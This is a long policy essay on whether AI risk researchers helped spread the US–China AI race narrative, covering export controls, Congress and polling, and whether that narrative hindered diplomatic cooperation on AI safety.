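| Joint statement | Reached several times: Bletchley, two UN resolutions and Lima |
| Regular dialogue | Promised at Woodside; one meeting in Geneva |
| Incident channel | Under consideration at Woodside; none established |
| Shared testing practice | None |
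| Verified limit on development | None, and not on the announced agenda for Geneva |

Some of the joint statements were easier for China to accept than others. It could sign the Bletchley Declaration as one of many countries, and it lost nothing by supporting a UN resolution on development. In Lima, it accepted an American proposal on nuclear weapons in a statement with the United States alone, two months after declining similar language in Seoul. This is modest evidence that patient diplomacy could change China's position even during the race.

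The 2023–2024 record fits the critics' argument best on shared testing. Washington had ruled out technical collaboration before its officials reached Geneva, so on this point the United States refused first. On 20 and 21 November 2024, less than a week after the Lima meeting, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met for the first time, in San Francisco. The network brings together government bodies that study and test advanced AI. Its founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They aimed, among other things, to develop common testing methods.

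China was not a member. It had no national AI safety institute at the time, but Australia was a member without one, so the lack of an institute cannot fully explain the exclusion that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke complain of.

An American official could have wanted to keep China out without believing in a race to AGI. To test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, experts need to know which information would help that person, and the results may show others how to get past the model's safeguards. Singer favours talks with China on testing but would still exclude such details from them. These concerns justify limits on what the members share with China, but they don't obviously justify excluding it from discussions about how to run a sound test. The belief that China was a rival to beat may have contributed to that exclusion.

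## Who spread the race story, and how much came from AI risk researchers

The critics' first premise is that security-oriented researchers created or materially spread the belief that China was a rival to beat. That belief was already several years old when the two delegations met in Geneva. The dates count against the researchers having created it, since American fears of losing an AI race began in 2017, before Congress set up the NSCAI in 2018 and CSET opened in 2019. It is harder to settle whether they materially spread it, partly because the story changed as different people took it up.

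### From China's 2017 plan to the Pentagon

The Chinese government's AI plan gave Americans something to react to. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes its call to "firmly seize the strategic initiative in the new stage of international competition". The plan also set a target of a $150 billion AI industry by 2030 and listed a lack of high-end chips among China's weaknesses. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) reports that some Americans saw the plan as the start of a new period of technological competition. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS went further, describing a contest at least as consequential as the space race.

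Technology executives soon used the story too. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. Transformer, which takes the episode from The New Yorker, adds that one official later concluded "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Altman was describing a race to AGI, not just commercial competition, before CSET existed.

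Mark Zuckerberg used a commercial version of the race story in 2018, when senators questioned him about the misuse of Facebook users' data by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. If Congress restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, he said, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, considers this typical. Its *AI Arms Race 2.0* lists a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill among the measures that opponents attacked with the same argument. More recently, the race has also become an argument for subsidies and public investment.

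The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. Scale's chief executive at the time, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. These events don't prove that the warnings caused the spending or that the executives were insincere, but the executives had a strong reason to tell the race story whether or not any researcher had told it first.

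The NSCAI, Eric Schmidt's fifteen-member commission, brought several of these groups together. Its members included senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and Jason Matheny, an AI risk researcher and the founding director of CSET. In its final report in March 2021, the commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans" and proposed a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. Defense One's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) welcomed the report as the "opening salvo" of a national technology strategy.

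The commission's report also recommended a dialogue with China on how AI affects stability in a crisis. It urged Washington to seek commitments from China and Russia that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, which is close to what Biden obtained from Xi in Lima more than three years later. So one of the most influential official statements of the race story included a plan for negotiating with China. The report can't be attributed wholly to AI risk researchers, since people from industry outnumbered them on the commission.

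### How it became a race to AGI

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, key members of the Biden administration grew more concerned about AGI. According to Transformer, policymakers adopted the ideas that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. These ideas came from AI risk research far more than Zuckerberg's warning did. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had discussed decisive strategic advantage at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

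The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), by the technology consultant Paul Triolo, argues that Bostrom was not thinking of great-power rivalry. That seems only partly right, because Rendall and colleagues cite Bostrom's book on how a state might use superintelligence to take over the world and on the temptation to start a war to stop it. But Bostrom was analysing a danger, and others turned his analysis into advice to build superintelligence first.

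Triolo also traces a change in "compute governance", the proposal to control AI by controlling the hardware needed to build it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by researchers concerned with misuse by anyone, already discussed hardware. In 2021 and 2022, Triolo says, the concern narrowed to China, both as a likely misuser of AI and as a possible first builder of AGI. He gives little evidence for this, but he does offer one striking example, Dario Amodei. In 2017 Amodei warned that a US–China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". By 2024 he was arguing that democracies should stay ahead and restrict China's access to chips.

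The "entente strategy" that Tegmark attacked appears in Amodei's October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, which credits it to a draft from RAND. According to Transformer's summary of the essay, the democracies would use their lead to offer authoritarian countries a choice between becoming liberal democracies, in return for a share of AI's economic benefits, and facing a superior military. RAND's draft is the clearest known case of a security-oriented institution contributing to a prominent version of the race story.

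The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) argues that Anthropic's position is incoherent, because the company favours international governance that would need China's cooperation but wants to deny China advanced chips. The two aims are compatible if the chips are a bargaining tool. However, the entente strategy would require the Chinese Communist Party to give up power, which it could hardly accept. A narrower offer to relax chip controls in return for specific safety measures would not have that problem.

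Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, took the argument to a wide audience. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on how to control AI systems more capable than people, and part of his case for racing was about safety. He argued that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" some of it by slowing down at the critical moment to make its systems safe, while a country with no lead could not pause without falling behind. He called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants, warning that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He then founded a fund, now reportedly worth more than $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

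Rendall and colleagues object that, for this plan to work, the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war, and then intimidate or disarm the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. It would also need a president who wanted to use the lead to improve safety. This is a good objection to the plan's feasibility, but Aschenbrenner matters to premise 1 because he gave people worried about losing control of AI a reason to favour racing.

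Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It asked Congress to let the government sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give the project a DX rating, the Pentagon's highest priority for supplies. The proposal resembles Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government-led AGI project, but this is weak evidence that he influenced it, because others had used the Manhattan Project comparison before. Altman was using it in 2017, and Samuel Hammond used it in Politico in 2023 to argue for a project on AI safety. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, was also an adviser to Palantir's chief executive.

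Researchers who opposed a race sometimes spread the race story too. *AI 2027*, a scenario that AI risk researchers published in April 2025, imagines American developers who fear they will "catastrophically lose to China" if they stop. In one ending they slow down and things go well, and in the other they race and AI takes over. The scenario was a warning against racing, but it made sense only if readers imagined a close contest between the two countries. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* dismisses it as speculative science fiction.

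### Industry, government and researchers

The main attempt to sort out who promoted the story is *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, a history of how the technology industry used the race with China to pursue a political agenda. Transformer's article, written by one of the co-authors, builds the account from public statements, lobbying material, government contracts and people's careers. These sources are good evidence of who told the story and what they stood to gain. They can't be used to measure how much each promoter changed officials' minds, because we can't observe what the officials would have believed otherwise.

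The study's central finding is that companies invoked China to support quite different policies, including export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Rendall and colleagues also cite the study for the argument that racing encourages secrecy and makes joint research on AI safety harder. Transformer reports that a group including CSET, RAND, and Schmidt and his Special Competitive Studies Project appears to have shaped official thinking under Biden. Under Trump, influence passed to a larger group with ties to Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel. The table combines this account with the earlier examples.

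| Who told the story | What they said China threatened | What they usually asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | American firms' commercial lead | Lighter regulation, and later public investment |
| Defence contractors | American military superiority | A larger Pentagon budget for AI |
| Government commissions | Technological leadership and, by 2024, the lead in AGI | Research money, chip controls and a crash programme |
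| Some AI risk researchers and safety-minded companies | A chance for democracies to build AGI first | Chip controls, and a lead large enough to allow caution |

Some of these people and organisations fit more than one row. Amodei runs a company and has worked on AI safety for years, and Aschenbrenner went from research to investment. OpenAI is also hard to place in 2017, when it was a non-profit laboratory with a stated mission of safe AI and had received a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Whether researchers did a great deal to spread the race story or rather little therefore depends on whether one counts these cases as researchers or as industry.

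Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds both Transformer and the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, is another of the study's co-authors. Despite this funding, the article names the foundation as a funder of CSET and RAND. Outsiders cannot judge whether the funding affected how the article divided responsibility between industry and researchers. A review by He and Heeks of writing on the "AI cold war" provides some independent support for the emphasis on industry. It concludes that the narrative exaggerates Chinese capabilities and serves the commercial interests of technology firms and defence contractors.

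The change of administration in January 2025 is a rough test of how much the story depended on the Biden-era network. Trump's advisers included people who rejected its main premise. Sriram Krishnan, who came from Andreessen Horowitz, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Yet race language remained as common. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes, the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell also wanted to "win against China". Politicians and companies could evidently keep the story going without the researchers around CSET. The test cannot show how well they would have done if those researchers had never helped to establish it.

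Industry also used the race story against people worried about AI risk. In 2024 AI safety organisations supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models. Andreessen Horowitz funded a campaign website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for Trump's AI plan, using it to support requests ranging from faster data centre construction to looser copyright rules.

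### How much influence the researchers had

The best evidence of the researchers' influence is where they worked. Matheny studied existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, founded CSET, served on the NSCAI, advised on technology in the Biden White House and went on to lead RAND. Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra also moved from CSET to the White House, where CSET and NSCAI alumni helped design the chip controls. Chhabra led the American delegation at the Geneva talks, so one of the chief negotiators came from the network that critics blame for preventing cooperation.

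Grants made some of these careers possible. Open Philanthropy helped launch CSET with $55 million and supported the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during Biden's presidency. These posts gave people concerned about AI risk access that most academics never have. But we can't tell from the posts what the fellows advised, and a fellow who arrived with no strong view of China could easily have picked one up in Washington.

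CSET's publications provide more direct evidence. By 2020, its researchers were arguing for controls on chip technology. Saif Khan, who later joined the White House staff, urged Congress in 2021 to use such controls to keep democracies ahead in advanced chips. In the same testimony, he recommended looking for ways to work with China to avoid "races to the bottom". Triolo, a severe critic of the researchers, calls CSET an early driver of the focus on China and says that its former staff heavily influenced Jake Sullivan. But he also traces the chip controls to a second main source, the belief in national-security circles that the United States should exploit technologies that rivals depend on.

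By the end of Biden's term, senior White House officials were preoccupied with the race. Axios journalists wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation they had with the president's most senior officials came back to China. Given the evidence from careers, funding and publications, AI risk researchers probably helped to spread the AGI version of the story among the officials who made AI policy. There is much less reason to think they were responsible for the commercial and military versions, which had powerful sponsors from the start.

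### CSET's research on Chinese weaknesses

CSET's defenders reply that its researchers spent much of their time correcting exaggerated claims about China, and its publications support this. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019), Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold provisionally estimated from public documents that China's government spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, far less than the tens of billions a year that some people had suggested.

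CSET's Helen Toner, with Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Foreign Affairs, 2023) that the United States could regulate AI without losing its lead, because Chinese language models lagged behind American ones and relied heavily on American research and technology. Zuckerberg had told the Senate the opposite. Ding had made a similar argument in 2018 at Bostrom's institute, in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, which scored China's overall AI capacity at about half that of the United States.

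Other AI risk researchers had attacked the race framing from the beginning. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh published a warning about it in 2018, and *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cited that warning in support of global cooperation. Because the field included some of the story's earliest critics as well as some of its promoters, blaming AI risk researchers as a group is unfair.

This defence is limited because showing that China is behind corrects an exaggerated threat without challenging the assumption that the United States must stay ahead. It can even make racing look more attractive. If Chinese laboratories depend on American technology, a hawkish official may conclude that cutting them off will work. CSET's findings were useful both to people who wanted to calm Washington and to people who wanted to press an American advantage, and the centre employed some of each.

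The work playing down the race also became dated quickly. Less than two years after the Foreign Affairs article, the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that convinced many Americans the race was close. David Sacks said the models showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

Spreading an accurate warning would be different from spreading a false one. The race story contains at least two claims about China. The first is that its government wants the country to lead the world in AI, a goal the government openly declared in its 2017 plan. The second is that China is racing to build AGI before the United States to gain a lasting advantage.

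Official plans give the second claim little support. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI plan, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to get AI into use across the economy, and its most urgent concerns are growth and an ageing population. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, likewise finds that Chinese policy is broadening from developing AI to also spreading its use through the economy.

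The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China released in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This is cautious language for a national priority, and the Chinese term can mean either AGI or "general-purpose" AI that is useful in many industries. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed the balance of power between countries even though no country won a race to develop them.

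Investment plans support the same conclusion. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared those of the largest companies. Alibaba intended to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026. That averages more than $160 billion each, roughly nine times Alibaba's annual figure. These figures are hard to reconcile with Wang's earlier claim that China was outspending the United States three to one, although he may have been counting only some kinds of spending.

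Low spending is weaker evidence about intentions than it looks. Chan attributes the shortage of computing power at Chinese laboratories to US export controls and limited capital, and a company that cannot buy chips may want AGI just as much as one that can. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI argues that, with fewer advanced chips and less money, it would not make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on ever-larger models, while China's industrial base gives it an advantage in applying AI. If so, China's present emphasis on applications may partly reflect its constraints, and could change if they eased.

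The strongest case that China is racing starts with its laboratories. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said since 2023 that the company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only the beginning and artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal. The leaders of Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, have also said they are pursuing AGI. Such statements can be marketing, as Altman's perhaps were in 2017, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that only Americans talk this way.

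There are also official signs of China's ambition in AI. In 2018 Xi called on China to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, called for attention to developing general AI. Amadori and colleagues cite the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in investment, and a Reuters report that the authorities had told AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States for security reasons. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) attributes China's progress to "a broad national effort". A government that wanted to conceal an AGI programme would also have no reason to put it in a five-year plan.

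Most of these signs fit a campaign for industrial leadership at least as well as a race to AGI. Xi named no finish line, and the Politburo used the same ambiguous term as the planners. The Chinese government has also made no concerted move to bring the country's computing power under central control, which is stronger evidence against a race to AGI. Transformer argues that a government could not mount a serious AGI effort at scale without that step. A secret programme is possible, but nobody has produced good evidence of one, and large data centres are difficult to hide.

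Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment sees a more practical outlook in Beijing. He says in Transformer's article that party leaders have long asked what a technology can do for their economic, political and social goals five years from now, and that the AI+ plan continues this approach.

In Gulf News' *What the US–China race for AI dominance means for energy security and markets*, Henrietta Levin of CSIS says that both governments increasingly believe AI could decide their wider competition, but that Americans are racing towards AGI while China concentrates on applying existing technology. Her description fits most of the evidence. If she is right, Ó hÉigeartaigh goes slightly too far in attributing the race story almost entirely to people associated with the United States. His claim is stronger for AGI, where American officials acted on a belief about Beijing's intentions that the public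 evidence did not support.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also argues, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. This weakens the story of a race between governments, but it also makes China's official plans less reassuring. DeepSeek and Alibaba may not need a government order to pursue AGI, just as OpenAI and Anthropic did not.

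## Hostility to China in Washington before AI became an issue

The critics' second premise is that the story about China's AI ambitions changed what American politicians would do. Even if the story was false, it did harm only if this premise is true. Those who doubt it say that Washington had turned against China before most politicians had thought about AI, so an agreement on AI risk had little chance whatever researchers said. Five measures show this turn against China.

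| Date | Measure | Part that AI played |
|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | The Wolf Amendment bars NASA from working with China | None |
| December 2017 | Trump's National Security Strategy treats China as a rival eroding American security and prosperity | Small: AI is one of several emerging technologies it mentions |
| July 2018 | Trump imposes the first tariffs of the trade war | Indirect: the complaint was about how China acquired American technology |
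| May 2019 | The Commerce Department puts the telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List | None in the official grounds, which concerned sanctions on Iran |
| January 2023 | The House votes 365–65 to create a Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) | Small: the committee's remit covers economic, technological and security competition |

The Wolf Amendment is the best evidence that hostility alone could block technical cooperation. Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman worried about espionage and human rights, had it written into a spending law. It barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money on joint work with China unless Congress specifically approved. A month later, the science office held talks with Chinese officials. Congress's auditors concluded that this broke the law, but the Justice Department maintained that Congress could not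 stop a president's staff from conducting diplomacy. Congress has kept renewing the restriction on NASA. Yet this near-total ban on joint projects still left room for a small exchange to prevent accidents. In 2021, NASA exchanged data with China to keep their spacecraft from colliding in orbit around Mars.

Both parties supported the later measures, and 146 Democrats joined the Republicans in voting for the Select Committee. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* dates "great power competition" to the 2017 strategy and notes that Biden continued it. According to ICAS's *Trade 'n Tech Dispatch* (2024), his administration was keeping Trump's tariffs in May 2024, the month of the Geneva talks, and raising the one on Chinese electric cars to 102.5 per cent. It also revoked licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell Huawei certain chips.

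Only the Wolf Amendment clearly came before the AI race story, which took hold in 2017. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, written during Trump's first term, includes China's 2017 AI plan among the things that alarmed Washington. According to the paper, the United States responded with tariffs, tighter screening of Chinese investment, scrutiny of academic exchanges and more prosecutions for economic espionage. Fear of Chinese AI was therefore a small part of the general hostility almost from the start, which makes the two hard to separate.

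### What Americans thought of China

Public opinion of China worsened over the same period. *Americans' views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026) compiles two decades of Pew Research Center polls. The table adds earlier answers, from the Pew Research Center (2026), to a question on whether China is a partner, a competitor or an enemy.

| Poll | Unfavourable view, by phone | Unfavourable view, online panel | China is an enemy |
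|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 35% | – | – |
| 2012 | 40% | – | 15% (phone) |
| 2016 | 55% | – | – |
| 2018 | 48% | – | – |
| Spring 2020 | 66% | 79% | – |
| Summer 2020 | 73% | – | 26% (phone) |
| Spring 2022 | – | 82% | 25% |
| Spring 2023 | – | 83% | 38% |
| Spring 2024 | – | 81% | 42% |
| Spring 2025 | – | 77% | 33% |
| 2026 | – | 71% | 28% |

People gave harsher answers online than by phone, as the two results for spring 2020 show, so the columns do not form one continuous series. In the phone polls alone, unfavourable views of China rose 25 points between 2018 and summer 2020, during the trade war and the start of the pandemic.

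Public dislike of China had almost reached its peak by spring 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. It barely changed over the next two years, while the idea of a race to AGI was spreading among officials, so that idea did little to make the public dislike China. The share of people calling China an enemy rose sharply in those years, but part of the rise reversed a brief dip from 35 per cent in January 2022. The suspected spy balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023 was also a much more visible reason for alarm than AI.

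Public opinion has since softened. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 53 per cent of Americans favoured friendly cooperation and engagement with China in July 2025, up from 40 per cent a year earlier. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura 2026) reports that the figure had reached 57 per cent by July 2026. Technology is a partial exception, since 68 per cent in the 2025 survey still wanted to stop American companies selling sensitive high-tech products to China, although support among Democrats had dropped from 78 to 56 per cent in a year. In the same survey, 62 per cent said avoiding a military conflict with China was a very important goal, and 58 per cent said the same of keeping the American lead in technology. An agreement to prevent AI accidents could appeal to people who want both.

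Officials, not voters, negotiate with China, and they can stay hostile after public hostility has faded. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favours diplomatic restraint, argues that this has happened. The polls are better evidence of how free politicians were to act than of what they believed.

### If hostility was enough on its own

An outcome is overdetermined when more than one cause would have been enough to produce it. Suppose a senator would reject a joint US–China laboratory for testing AI because she expects Chinese spies to use it. If a think tank then persuades her that the two countries are racing to AGI, she has a second reason to vote no, but she would have voted no anyway. If most of Congress was like her, race framing made no difference to the laboratory's chances, however widely researchers had spread it.

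A version of this view appeared before ChatGPT in Pascal and Hwang's *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (2019), which said AI "has gotten caught up" in the race narrative as great-power competition returned to Washington. They compared the anxiety to American fears of the Soviet Union in the 1950s and of Japan's economy in the 1980s, and thought it was really about American insecurity. On this account, the people who promoted the AI race were using existing hostility. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that the usefulness of this hostility was an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

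Hostility to China often failed to prevent agreements. In 2015, when 54 per cent of Americans viewed China unfavourably, Obama and Xi agreed not to sponsor hacking to steal commercial secrets, though Brookings mentions later reports that China had resumed the practice. At Woodside in 2023, when 83 per cent of Americans viewed China unfavourably, Biden and Xi agreed to cooperate against the fentanyl trade and to talk about AI.

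Hostility to China also did not determine which AI policies politicians supported. Mark Zuckerberg cited competition with China to argue that Congress should not restrict innovation, while Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, cited it to argue that Washington should take the lead in writing AI laws, as Martina and Hunnicutt reported. The NSCAI recommended official talks on AI safety in its 2019 interim report, as Pascal and Hwang note, and its final report paired rivalry with a plan for negotiation. A politician who distrusted Beijing could accept any of these positions. Race framing may have mattered by persuading some of these politicians that talks on AI safety, like sales of chips, would help China win.

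This reply is convincing for talks and statements, which a president can arrange without Congress. It is weaker for a verified limit on AI development, which might take the form of a treaty and so need two-thirds of the Senate. In the days before the Woodside meeting, at least 20 Republican senators signed a statement demanding "Concrete Deliverables, Not More Concessions" from it, going by the names that the Office of Senator Roger Wicker (2023) and the Office of Senator Jim Risch (2023) published. Thirty-four senators can defeat a treaty. The 20 had not promised to oppose every agreement with China, but a treaty's supporters would have started at a disadvantage even if nobody had ever spoken of an AI race.

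### The price of talking to China

Like the senators, Republicans on the Select Committee objected before the Woodside summit. In a letter to Biden released by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2023), they called the summit a culmination of his efforts to engage with China. According to Taiwan News, they set out ten demands for Xi and told Biden to give up "zombie engagement" if Xi refused them. The day after the summit, The Washington Times (2023) reported that critics of the planned AI talks were warning that a communist government could not be trusted. Biden went ahead despite these objections. They were objections to any dealings with Beijing, and would have applied equally to talks on other subjects.

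Little evidence suggests that the Geneva meeting provoked Congress. The clearest evidence of the mood in Congress is the ENFORCE Act, a bill to let the Commerce Department control exports of AI systems. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Bill to Stop Adversaries from Gaining Access* (2024) lists two sponsors from each party. They introduced the bill the week before the Geneva talks, so it was not a response to them. Eight days after the talks, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3.

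Alper (2024), in *US lawmakers advance bill to make it easier to curb exports*, reported that the bill would also let the department bar Americans from working with foreigners on AI systems that threatened national security. Its Republican sponsor, Michael McCaul, said in remarks published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee that this covered American laboratories working with the CCP. An administration could have used this power to block shared testing with Chinese institutions, or left it unused. The bill did not become law, but the lopsided vote supports the view that legislators in both parties were extending an existing suspicion of China to AI research.

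Congress has been less effective than its language suggests, and a president willing to ignore its hostility to China has had considerable freedom to deal with Beijing. In January 2026 Brian Mast, McCaul's successor as committee chairman, said that another bill would keep advanced chips from "Chinese commie spies" (Ripon Advance, *House Foreign Affairs Committee passes Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act*). Five months later, neither that bill nor a similar one from Senator Jim Banks was law, despite support from both parties (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Members of both parties had also attacked Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, MeriTalk reported.

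On 29 April 2026, Bernie Sanders hosted a roughly 75-minute discussion of AI's dangers at the Capitol. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi, the dean of a Beijing institute for AI safety, joined online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) and other coverage. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reported that Xue acknowledged the rivalry between the US and China but proposed "safe zones" for cooperation on AI safety.

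Some of the attacks on Sanders were about China in general. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that he respected the senator's concerns about AI but would not discuss them with "foreign adversaries". A conservative commentator called Sanders a communist. Other objections were closer to the race framing. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Representative Pat Harrigan made both kinds of objection. He pointed to Tsinghua's ties with the Communist Party and complained that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus while Sanders was offering China "a seat at the table" on American AI policy.

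Sanders answered that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could sit down too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). His point looked stronger within days, because the two governments were considering official talks that Bessent himself would lead, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Transformer. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns among conservatives, told Axios that Washington must speak to China "from a position of strength" and that Trump knew the CCP was an adversary. Trump could present talks as tough bargaining, while critics treated a panel organised by a left-wing senator as surrender.

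The episode shows that engagement was politically damaging, but Sanders's case doesn't show how damaging it would have been for others. He had won another six-year term in 2024 and had little to fear from Fox News. A more vulnerable politician who privately wanted cooperation might have kept quiet, leaving no public record of having been deterred. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* described him as the only prominent politician calling for serious international cooperation on AI risk. Others may have been afraid to join him, or they may just have disagreed.

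### Comparing AI with other fields

One way to separate the effect of race framing from that of general hostility to China is to compare AI with subjects that nobody described as a race. If general hostility alone was responsible, official cooperation with China should have shrunk at a similar rate in AI, cancer research and climate science. If race framing had a separate effect, cooperation on AI should have shrunk faster, especially after 2022.

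The two governments' science and technology agreement fits the second pattern better. They first signed it in 1979 and renewed it for decades. In December 2024, when American views of China were still close to their worst, they extended it for five years but limited it to basic research. They excluded critical and emerging technologies, an American category that includes AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. Hostility had not ended scientific cooperation, but it had led officials to limit it to subjects they considered safe. Because the exclusion covered more than AI, it reflected a wider fear of losing technological advantages, and stories about AGI alone cannot explain it.

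Evidence from university and company research supports the same conclusion, at least in the early years. Brookings found growing numbers of joint US–Chinese scientific papers and deep joint investment in AI companies during the trade war. A proper test would track joint papers in AI and other fields through the following years and account for the pandemic and the prosecutions of scientists, which disrupted US–Chinese research in every field.

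Changes since 2024 give some support to the explanation that older hostility to China limited cooperation. Americans became less hostile to China and official AI talks resumed, while race language remained as common as before. But warmer public opinion probably didn't cause the talks to resume. Most of the improvement between 2025 and early 2026 came from Democrats, and a Republican administration reopened the talks. Kafura found that 63 per cent of Republicans who support Trump's MAGA movement still wanted to limit China's power rather than cooperate with it. Trump could resume talks without first winning over these voters or dropping race language.

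## Export controls or rhetoric as the cause of Chinese reluctance

Chinese delegates in Geneva objected to American restrictions on AI, the most important of which were then 19 months old. The objection bears on the critics' third premise, that race framing rather than something else made a government refuse agreements. Beijing might have held back because Americans talked so much about winning, because Washington had cut off China's supply of chips, or because Chinese officials saw the cut-off as proof that the talk was serious.

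### What Washington restricted

The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau required a licence to send China powerful chips, advanced chipmaking machines and parts for supercomputers. It adopted a "presumption of denial" for most applications, so the requirement worked as a ban. The table takes its definition of a supercomputer from the bureau and the other thresholds from CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*.

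| Item | Threshold in October 2022 |
|---|---|
| AI chips | At least 300 trillion operations a second, and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second |
| Supercomputers | At least 100 quadrillion high-precision operations a second, within 41,600 cubic feet |
| Machines for making processors | Roughly the 16-nanometre generation or better |
| Machines for making short-term memory | The 18-nanometre generation or better |
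| Machines for making long-term memory | 128 layers or more |

Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The connection threshold therefore covered chips for data centres but not those for video game consoles. But the controls applied only to chips that reached both thresholds, so one that performed 400 trillion operations and exchanged 400 gigabytes a second would have been legal to export. Nvidia soon designed two modified chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800.

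Factories outside the United States make many advanced chips, which an ordinary export rule would not have covered. The bureau therefore used the foreign direct product rule, which applies American law to some foreign goods made with American technology. A foreign seller needs a US licence if the product is of a controlled type, its production depended on specified American software, technology or equipment, and the seller knows the product is going to China. For example, if a Chinese company designs an AI chip and hires a Taiwanese factory that uses American machines to make it, the factory cannot ship the chip to China without a US licence, even though no American company designed, made or sold it. According to CSIS, a factory that ignored the rule would risk losing its supply of American machines.

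The bureau tightened the controls several times. In October 2023 it banned the A800 and H800 and extended the restrictions to Chinese companies' overseas facilities. In December 2024 it restricted the fast memory that AI chips need and applied the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking machines, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for AI chip sales worldwide.

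### The officials who designed the controls

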